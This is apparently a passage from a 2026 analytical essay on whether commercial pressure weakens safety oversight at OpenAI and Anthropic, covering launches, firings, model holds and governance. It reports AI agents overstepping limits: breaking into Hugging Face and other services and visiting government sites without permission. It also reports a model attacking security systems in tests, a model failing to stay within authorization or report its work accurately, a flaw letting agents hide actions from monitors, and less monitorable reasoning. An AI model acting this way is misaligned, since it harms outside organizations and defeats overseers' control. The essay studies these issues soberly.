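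McCauley's testimony was closer to the critics' argument. When she joined the board, she believed OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors, but that depended on the company's leaders keeping the directors informed. By 2023, she testified, doubts were growing about whether the board was really overseeing the for-profit arm, at a time when the safety stakes "were going to get a lot higher". Like Campbell, she worried mainly about later models. A habit of skipping reviews that might do little harm with GPT-4 Turbo could do much more with a model that can break into well-protected computer systems.

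### GPT-4o and the launch party

In the summer of 2023, OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously. The following spring, some members of its safety team felt pressured to rush a new testing protocol so that GPT-4o could launch on the May date OpenAI's leaders had set. Three people described this anonymously to reporters, in an article carried by the Sun Journal. The testing reportedly took one week. OpenAI had invited employees to a party celebrating the product before the testing began. The company denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

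The protocol was supposed to prevent catastrophic harm, but the early invitations suggest that the people in charge didn't expect its results to stop the launch. They may have been right, since OpenAI didn't treat a model as High under its Preparedness Framework until 14 months later. But a test that can't change the launch date is a weak check, even when the model turns out to be safe.

The commercial stakes were high because GPT-4o was going to power ChatGPT, but the reported complaints were about the schedule. Companies also keep to launch dates for ordinary reasons besides revenue, such as having booked an event or wanting to beat a rival's announcement. The case is good evidence of haste. It would also be evidence that money overrode an internal check if someone on the safety team had asked for more time and a manager had refused because of the cost.

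Many safety-minded employees left OpenAI around then. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight recent departures in May 2024, including Leike's. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. These complaints were mostly about the company's priorities, so we can't learn much from them about GPT-4o in particular.

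OpenAI had foreseen the problem and promised to hold drills to check whether its safety work could withstand "the pressures of our business and our own culture", the Lokmat Times reported. In 2025 it revised its testing policy to focus on "specific risks that matter most" and dropped persuasion from the list, according to CyberScoop. After security researchers raised concerns about another model, GPT-4.1, OpenAI said its safety reports focused on releases with a plausible chance of reaching a new danger threshold. Less capable models therefore get less scrutiny by design. This is a sensible use of a safety team's time if the company can guess in advance which models are dangerous, but testing is partly meant to find that out.

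Releases have also become more frequent. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes a July 2026 memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that release cycles had "come down greatly" and that safety work was harder to coordinate than ever. Chen put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, which he said would give them an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions. The change also makes one executive responsible for both research and safety, and she may have to choose between them when a deadline is close. But two months later OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, so by then a test result could stop a flagship launch.

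### Three researchers dismissed in autumn 2026

The most serious recent dispute was about how OpenAI should design future models and how much it should let outsiders see, not about a particular launch.

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers read this text, known as the chain of thought, to catch misbehavior. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a 2025 paper on preserving researchers' ability to do this before they joined OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, staff at several developers discussed designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps. Such models might be more capable but would be harder to monitor. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a proposal that companies agree not to build them. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, according to a Wall Street Journal report that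 Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused" but, according to Mediafax, acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI then began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked Balesni, Korbak and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later. They deny leaking anything confidential, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

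The explanations they say they received are hard to reconcile. Korbak wrote that a manager told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She described one recent case as a mistake she had reported immediately, and said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

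On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's directors and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers talk openly with outside safety groups. Reporter.gr, citing CNBC, describes a firmer request to stop developing, for now, models that would make monitoring harder. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also feared their former colleagues were now "afraid to speak". Balesni wrote separately that OpenAI had dismissed them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", as quoted in the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

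OpenAI replied the next day that the researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In the statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company also mentioned a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, but did not specify it. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It agreed that keeping models open to monitoring would take a commitment from the whole industry, itself included, and said it was about to sign contracts with outside assessors.

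A developer has legitimate reasons to protect its designs, since a leak could help a rival catch up whatever the leaker's motives. OpenAI isn't unusual in keeping model architectures secret, as Anthropic's agreement to give METR staff much the same access as employees also excludes architectures. But a company could use the same policies as a pretext to get rid of persistent critics. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz recalls that OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 for allegedly leaking information, and that Aschenbrenner says his real offense was taking security concerns to the board. Mowshowitz thinks this history justifies suspicion, but he accepts that OpenAI could have good reasons that it can't easily publish.

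The case shows commercial and safety stakes rising together, because the details of a model's design are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and outsiders need some of those details to judge whether anyone can monitor the model. The case is much weaker evidence that an internal check was neutralized. None of the three people OpenAI dismissed could stop a release, and nobody has shown that the company dismissed them to protect revenue. What happens to the people who remain would be better evidence. If the outside assessors get real access and OpenAI's researchers can talk to them freely, the damage to oversight may be small.

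### The donation that OpenAI's staff opposed

In *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), Semafor reported on a staff revolt that did change a decision at OpenAI about a political donation. Greg Brockman, the president, and his wife Anna had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) that opposes strict AI rules, and had promised another $25 million.

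OpenAI employees pressed the company's head of global affairs about Leading the Future at a tense meeting in May 2026, one of them told Transformer. On 1 June the company published a post distancing itself from the group. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* disputes OpenAI's claim that it doesn't fund or direct the group, citing an operative of the group who had described the company as a "corporate funder" with "a say". *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that by July seven employees had given more than $215,000 to a rival group that supports tighter safety rules.

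Staff warned in internal messages that the donations were damaging OpenAI's reputation and could drive researchers to Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك"* (2026), which summarizes Semafor's report. The Brockmans dropped the second payment. Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman called the group a "distraction" at OpenAI.

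The $25 million was the couple's own money, and OpenAI said they had donated in a personal capacity. OpenAI earned that much in less than five hours at its run rate of about $50 billion. The rules mattered more commercially than the donation. Federal requirements could reduce the industry's profits if they slowed the release of new models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Leading the Future was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races. But one donation was unlikely to decide whether Congress passed such requirements, and the group kept the first $25 million and its other donors.

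The employees made their case partly in commercial terms. In November 2023 the threat that staff would leave for Microsoft helped defeat the board, and in 2026 the threat that researchers would leave for Anthropic helped move the president in the direction safety advocates wanted. The later campaign cost the employees little, though, because cancelling a donation did not reduce the value of their shares. We can't infer from it whether they would also support a long delay to a flagship model.

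### Money, haste and missing cases

None of these accounts shows that someone with the power to stop a launch objected to it and then dropped the objection because of revenue or investors. The accounts of the India test and the GPT-4o launch come closest.

| Case | What went wrong | Connection to money |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 enhancements, 2022 | Directors reportedly received a wrong account of approvals | Only OpenAI's general need for GPT-4 to succeed |
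| India test, 2022 | Microsoft did not wait for the safety board | A commercial partner wanted a better product, but its exact motive is unclear |
| Skipped review in Murati's testimony | Murati received a wrong account of legal advice | No motive established |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Testing had to fit a launch date | A deadline for a major product, with no evidence that revenue decided it |
| Dismissals, 2026 | The two sides disagree | Valuable secrets were involved, but the reason is disputed |
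| Brockman's donation, 2026 | Staff pressure succeeded | An interest in lighter regulation, which lost |

Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, argues that competition can leave oversight formally in place while reducing its influence over decisions. Two of the paper's mechanisms, shorter review times and safety teams that can only advise, fit the GPT-4o launch well. But the paper relies on public documents and reports about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and its case-study method is poorly suited to isolating causes. It names the pattern these accounts suggest but provides no separate evidence that competition produced it.

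Insiders' accounts are a skewed sample of launch decisions. Suppose safety staff object to ten launches, and management postpones seven and overrules the objections to the other three. If angry employees leak two of the overrulings but no postponements, the public sees two failures and no successes, even though the check worked 70% of the time. Court testimony adds to the imbalance, because Musk's lawyers had no reason to call witnesses about reviews that went well.

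Failures can also go unreported when employees who see a danger say nothing, and speaking out can cost them money. Kokotajlo said that he gave up equity in OpenAI so that he could criticize the company. If the people most likely to object leave or lose their jobs, later launches may provoke fewer objections without being any safer. We can therefore use leaks to show that a particular check failed, but not to estimate how often checks fail.

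The known cases also skew toward famous products, because the press is more likely to report a rushed review of ChatGPT's next model than one of an obscure internal tool. Even if a company were equally careless about everything, its known failures would cluster around its most valuable products, as the critics predict. The known launches were also not especially dangerous by later standards. All of them happened before OpenAI first treated a model as High, so they can't show whether its checks weaken as the danger increases.

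## Pauses and withheld models in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic held back models much more capable than the ones insiders had complained about, in some cases while asking investors for tens of billions of dollars. These decisions are the best evidence against the claim that commercial pressure neutralizes internal checks. Most of that evidence comes from the companies themselves, which explain what they paused and why but rarely say what it cost or who decided.

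### Limited access to Claude Mythos

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to invited organizations. By June the program, Project Glasswing, covered roughly 200 vetted organizations in more than fifteen countries, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay about Anthropic's plans to go public. Anthropic apparently limited access because of its own assessment of the model rather than in response to a public accident.

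The limit cost Anthropic any sales of Mythos it could have made outside the program, though everyone else could still buy its other models. It didn't stop Anthropic's valuation from rising from $380 billion to $965 billion between February and late May. The essay suggests that exclusive access even made Mythos more attractive, but fast-growing revenue better explains the rise.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version for the general public with filters on biology and cybersecurity. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Most of Fable's safeguards notified users when they blocked a request, but one made answers worse without notice if the model flagged someone as using it to develop a rival's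 frontier system. Researchers found this in the documentation within hours. About a day later Anthropic apologized and made the restriction visible, but kept it. A restriction that slows rivals also helps Anthropic's business, so limiting a model doesn't always mean sacrificing commercial interests.

Anthropic still used this arrangement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, so it kept its most dangerous product off the open market while it prepared for a record share sale. This is good evidence that a developer can maintain a costly restriction for months. It is weaker evidence that an internal check worked, because there is no sign that anyone in management wanted a wider release and was refused.

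### The Pentagon and the Commerce Department

In its most public refusal, Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. When negotiations collapsed in late February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries.

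Anthropic lost a $200 million contract, equal to about 4% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026. It told a court that the dispute endangered billions of dollars of revenue that year, although a company suing over an injury has a reason to estimate high. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company. In September a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, and by late October Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the fight could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended.

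Anthropic has therefore accepted a real cost, which it was still bearing eight months after the talks collapsed. But the dispute is a poor test of whether boards and safety teams can overrule management, because Anthropic's management defended the limits itself. The pressure also came from a government customer, which can punish a company in ways that investors and private customers cannot. The refusal may even have won Anthropic business elsewhere, since *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that it strengthened Anthropic's reputation among companies looking for AI they could trust.

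On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own staff, from using Fable or Mythos. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it had to switch off both models worldwide within hours. According to the same essay, the order came after Amazon's chief executive told the White House about a reported way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who reviewed a technical account of the problem, thought the model had worked as intended.

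The suspension had ended by the autumn, when Anthropic released newer versions of both models. The suspension cannot count as a success for internal checks, because Anthropic had no choice. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, helped bring it about, which suggests that investors do not always push for release. The suspension also showed every other developer that officials could take a flagship model off the market overnight.

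### OpenAI's holds in August

One reason OpenAI slowed down that summer was that its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. During the break-in, they also got into four other services that the company did not name, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed this pause and added that the largest planned run remained on hold.

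The other reason was that on the night of 6 August OpenAI concluded, from internal evaluations and expert assessments, that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The next day it paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required a slowdown until the safeguards were ready. Axios reported that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

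The break-in and the test result are hard to separate as causes. Earlier that week Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied its new measures were simply a reaction to the break-in, although the company's own statement lists the break-in as one of the two causes.

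OpenAI lifted the holds in stages. It restarted the large training run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the Astra hold began. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company had not announced a release date beforehand, so outsiders can't tell how late the model was.

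The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Its ordinary business seems to have done well during the pause. Work on customer products continued, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, stayed on sale. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, later said that the run rate had grown 20% from June to July, before Astra was available (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). Sales surged after Astra's launch, so the hold probably postponed some revenue.

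OpenAI also restricted a product it wanted to sell. According to Fortune (2026), the company saw defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. Yet at launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. Customers who paid for the ordinary version had to accept safeguards that OpenAI acknowledged would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

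The hold kept customers on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was less capable than Astra and may also have been less likely to respect its limits. OpenAI built a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. OpenAI reported that, with production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself.

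Anthropic made similar changes that month. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic found that its models had also breached real organizations during evaluations. In a post on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practice tasks. Pausing training can delay the next model, although halting tests doesn't directly reduce sales.

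### The September training pause

In September one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access through a configuration error. The company had also disclosed that some of its agents had visited government websites without permission. It paused training of its most capable models while it strengthened its defenses. To test these, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. It then barred internet access during training and resumed on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) places the start of the pause in the week of 21 September, so it lasted about ten days at most.

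OpenAI had promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and it judged for itself when it had them. It announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after the event. The day before, METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several vulnerabilities in an internal OpenAI system, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this.

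Sales continue during a training pause, so any harm to the business comes later, if the next model arrives late or turns out worse than a rival's. Ten days is short compared with the months it takes to train a frontier model, so this pause was probably a modest sacrifice.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI gave up more on 28 September, when it said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved flagship planned for October. Its researchers had raised concerns, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behavior. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in telling users what work it had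 done.

This looks more like an internal check working as intended than any other case in 2026. Researchers objected to a specific fault, and the company withdrew a valuable product. But neither Jain's statement nor the press reports show who made the decision. It could have been Jain, Altman or the board's safety committee. Altman may not have needed persuading, since he had joined other executives in calling for a slowdown.

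Neither customers nor the public want an assistant that exceeds its instructions, so this kind of fault did not force OpenAI to choose between them. The August hold on Astra is a harder test, because a hacking tool that works perfectly for its user can still harm other people.

OpenAI decided to withhold the model while it was in talks with investors. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* on 16 September that investors had offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. By late October the company had lowered its target to $1.25 trillion, in a round that people familiar with it described as a bridge to a share offering (Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). The first investors wired about $11 billion in November, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At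 $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. OpenAI had initially wanted at least $30 billion. Withholding the model may have added to investors' doubts about AI spending, though nobody quoted in these reports blames it.

By then OpenAI had already postponed its public share offering. It had filed confidentially in June, but on 11 September Altman ruled out an offering in 2026, telling Fortune that "given everything happening with safety", it was "an ill-advised moment to go public". The company was therefore not under pressure to defend a public offer price in the weeks around the GPT-6.1 decision. Altman had other reasons to wait, since OpenAI was losing far more money than Anthropic, but he cited safety. In December the company still hoped to list its shares in 2027.

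OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it announced the hold and 17 to 47 days later than if it had launched in October. OpenAI rated both Astra and its cheaper companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Astra was also its first public model to reach High in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The company expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters in response. So the hold gave OpenAI more time to prepare safeguards but did not stop the release of more dangerous models.

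The hold's financial cost is easier to bound than to measure. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter, according to people cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). That implies an outlook of around $62 billion and a gap of about $12 billion a year, or $1 billion a month. The quarter had a month left, so part of the gap may have closed. Even if the hold caused the whole gap, it was small compared with the more than $130 billion OpenAI had on its balance sheet at the end of September.

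The people cited in that report mostly blame GPT-6.2's weak reception. But GPT-6.2 was on sale only for the last two weeks of those two months, so it cannot explain why revenue was already flat in October. The absence of GPT-6.1 Astra might explain some of the flat revenue, especially if OpenAI had counted on that model in its forecast.

### Testing the explanations against the dates

These decisions have at least four possible explanations. The companies' internal checks may have worked, or public incidents and legal exposure may have forced them to stop. Pausing may have lost them little revenue because they had something else to sell. Or caution may have helped their sales. The table compares the decisions the companies made without a government order. In one of them, Anthropic postponed a new model's initial training by six weeks to improve protection against theft.

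| Decision | Public incident beforehand | What customers could buy meanwhile | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on Mythos Preview, spring | None linked to it | Other Claude models | Anthropic announced it |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause, summer | Hugging Face break-in | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI disclosed it on 18 August |
| Hold on Astra, August | Hugging Face break-in, by a different model | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI announced it the next day |
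| Anthropic's halted tests and training, August | Breaches during its own tests | Current Claude models | Anthropic disclosed it on 31 August |
| OpenAI's training pause, September | Agents on the internet and government sites | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI announced it within days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, September | The same incidents | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | A newspaper reported it, then OpenAI confirmed it |
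| Anthropic's postponed training, by October | None linked to it | Current Claude models | The prospectus |

Public incidents explain the timing best. Five of the seven decisions came in the three months after the break-in at Hugging Face, and several dealt with the same weaknesses in monitoring and network security. Legal exposure also grew. OpenAI eventually told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and any that suffered damage might sue. The Commerce Department's order in June had shown what officials could do to a model they considered dangerous. By August the Trump administration was working on a process for evaluating models before release, and OpenAI voluntarily told it about Astra's delay.

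But incidents cannot explain the limits on Mythos Preview, and they explain only part of the August hold on Astra. OpenAI imposed that hold after testing a model that had not broken into anything, and it acted under a policy it had first published in 2023. Perhaps OpenAI would have interpreted the test more leniently if there had been fewer incidents that summer. We can't check this, because OpenAI had never before had a model that might be Critical.

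If internal checks work, holds should follow bad test results and end when the company has dealt with the problem. The holds on Astra in August and GPT-6.1 Astra in September both fit this pattern. But we don't know of any disagreement in these cases where an executive wanted to go ahead and a board, committee or safety team refused. A company whose managers want to be careful will pause even if its checks are weak, and the weakness will appear only when the managers change their minds.

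Incidents can also strengthen internal checks. In the earlier model of resistance and pressure, a public break-in helps everyone who wants to hold a release back, because safety staff can point to real damage and executives fear a scandal. Internal checks would then be useful after an accident but unreliable before one, which is a serious limitation if the first accident could be catastrophic.

The substitute explanation fits GPT-6.1 Astra closely. OpenAI upgraded Sol to version 6.1 at its developer conference, the day after it announced that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. Customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra, which was only 25 days old. Based on the prices and discounts that Webtekno and InfoCity report, GPT-6.1 Sol cost $2 per million input tokens and GPT-6 Astra cost $10, so OpenAI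 had an up-to-date product at both ends of its range.

However, OpenAI must have planned the conference well in advance, and the new Sol was presumably ready before the decision on Astra. Releasing Sol made the hold on Astra easier to bear but gave OpenAI no reason to start it. The hold also had a commercial cost. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue, and OpenAI's sales stopped growing when it had hoped to catch up.

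The evidence that caution helps sales is mixed. Anthropic's valuation more than doubled in the months after it refused the Pentagon, though its sales were growing for many other reasons. OpenAI's revenue did not rise after it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The announcement came one day before technology executives met Trump at the White House, a useful time for OpenAI to look responsible. But The Wall Street Journal reported the decision first, and if OpenAI had mainly wanted to advertise its caution, it could have announced the model's failure itself.

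*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* offers a more careful version of the argument, that the market rewards only visible caution. Customers noticed the fight with the Pentagon but paid little attention when SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. Anthropic's valuation kept rising through both cuts. If the essay is right, a company has a commercial reason to refuse a controversial customer in public but much less reason to delay a training run that nobody outside knows about.

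### A pause with no incident and no substitute

Suppose a developer's tests reveal that its next flagship model poses a serious danger to outsiders. There has been no public accident, and the developer's current models are losing customers to a rival. Working internal checks should still lead it to pause until it fixes the problem. If companies pause only because of incidents and legal exposure, or only when they have a substitute to sell, it will probably go ahead. If they pause because caution helps sales, it will probably pause only if customers would hear about the danger and reward it for waiting.

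No known case from 2026 fits this description. Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview came closest to meeting the first condition, because they did not follow an incident. But Anthropic had other strong models to sell and its revenue was growing very quickly, so it could wait. The August hold on Astra involved a danger to outsiders and a delay that OpenAI called costly, but it came only weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and GPT-5.6 Sol was selling well.

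Anthropic's six-week postponement seems to have brought it no publicity until the prospectus appeared, so it is hard to explain as a way to win customers. But Anthropic kept selling its current models throughout, and a delay in initial training affects revenue only months later. Theft of a model would also hurt Anthropic, since the thief could use or sell the company's most valuable asset. The postponement therefore can't show what Anthropic would do if only outsiders were at risk.

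A developer that withholds a model will almost always have an older one to sell, so the commercial risk depends on how quickly customers would leave while they waited. OpenAI was more exposed to that risk in December 2026 than it had been in September. Its revenue was flat, investors were worried about its finances, and it wanted a successful listing in 2027. However, it was widening access to its models at that point, not withholding a flagship.

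On 2 December OpenAI agreed to supply GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol to Grok Build, a coding tool that SpaceX owns. Since August, OpenAI had planned to cut off Grok Build's access to its models because it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the new agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. Those protections may have resolved OpenAI's concern, or the need for revenue may have made OpenAI easier to satisfy. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

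## Who can say no under the charters, contracts and safety policies

OpenAI and Anthropic rarely disclose who decided to hold back a model, but their charters, contracts and safety policies establish who has the right to hold one back and how investors can respond.

### OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general

OpenAI needed the consent of the attorneys general of California and Delaware to restructure in 2025, because its business had developed under a charity and attorneys general protect charitable assets. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with the company that October. Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, accepted the plan on similar terms.

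Under these terms, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and can require extra safeguards or halt a release. When the for-profit company's directors decide a question of safety or security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. Anthropic's directors have to balance its mission and shareholders' returns, so on paper OpenAI has the stricter rule and also a stronger enforcer. An attorney general can go to court if OpenAI breaks these terms, whereas under Delaware law only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose.

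The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, but when the restructuring closed, the two boards had almost the same members. Zico Kolter, who leads the safety committee, was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The committee's three other members sat on both boards, so most of the people who could overrule a launch on the Foundation's behalf were also responsible for the company's business. The terms gave OpenAI a year to have at least one more Foundation director who did not sit on the company's board.

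The Foundation also has money at stake. The restructuring gave it about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, and gave Microsoft about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion. Later share sales have presumably reduced both percentages. A delay that lowered OpenAI's value by 1% would have cost the Foundation about $1.3 billion that it could have spent on charitable work. That would give its directors a legitimate reason to worry about the valuation, even though they would not lose the money personally.

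Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee has ever used its power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until the company had dealt with a risk. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

The agreement may not be permanent. One observer quoted in Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change it if the structure hindered a share offering "at a reasonable valuation". OpenAI hoped to list in 2027, so this pressure was likely to grow. The main difference between the agreement and a policy OpenAI writes for itself is that the company can't change the agreement alone.

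### Money that depended on the restructuring

Investors had no vote on OpenAI's structure, but they could make their funding conditional on it. They invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 and, according to press reports at the time, could ask for it back if OpenAI did not become a for-profit company within two years. The following spring, the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion. The total would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025, according to SoftBank's announcement.

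The $20 billion at risk was about equal to OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of that year. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October, two months before SoftBank's deadline. This is some of the clearest evidence that investors can influence a developer's internal checks without asking anyone to approve a dangerous model. No particular release was in dispute when investors made funding depend on changing the body that oversees the models.

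However, investors did not get the end to nonprofit control of the business that OpenAI had first proposed. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The nonprofit kept control because officials with no stake in the company could refuse their consent, which supports Toner and McCauley's view that self-governance needs an outside force behind it.

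### Votes and shares at Anthropic

Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its S-1 in June 2026 and amended it five times before publishing it on 26 October, according to The National Law Review. On the cover, Anthropic describes "a novel capital and corporate governance structure". The company has five classes of shares, most of which separate voting rights from financial interests.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
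|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

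The trust chooses most of the directors, and the founders' share decides the election of the rest. Public shareholders therefore can't elect a director against the founders' wishes. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes the company's warning that they cannot swing a vote "regardless of how they vote". They also can't force a merger or remove the board. If Anthropic holds back a model and the share price falls, investors can sell or complain. They may also be able to sue over how the directors balanced profit and purpose, since Delaware law allows such suits by shareholders who together own $2 million of a listed public benefit corporation's shares. At Anthropic's size, thousands of investors could meet that condition, and any of them could argue that the directors had been too cautious.

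The founders decide by majority how to cast their share's votes, so any four of the seven control it. International Business Times reports that the share lapses 450 days after the number of founders has stayed below three for 90 days, or about a year and a half in all. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) puts the delay at about three years. If exactly three founders remained, two people would control a majority of the votes at one of the world's most valuable companies. Once the founders' share is gone, the board will split into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. That would slow a hostile buyer.

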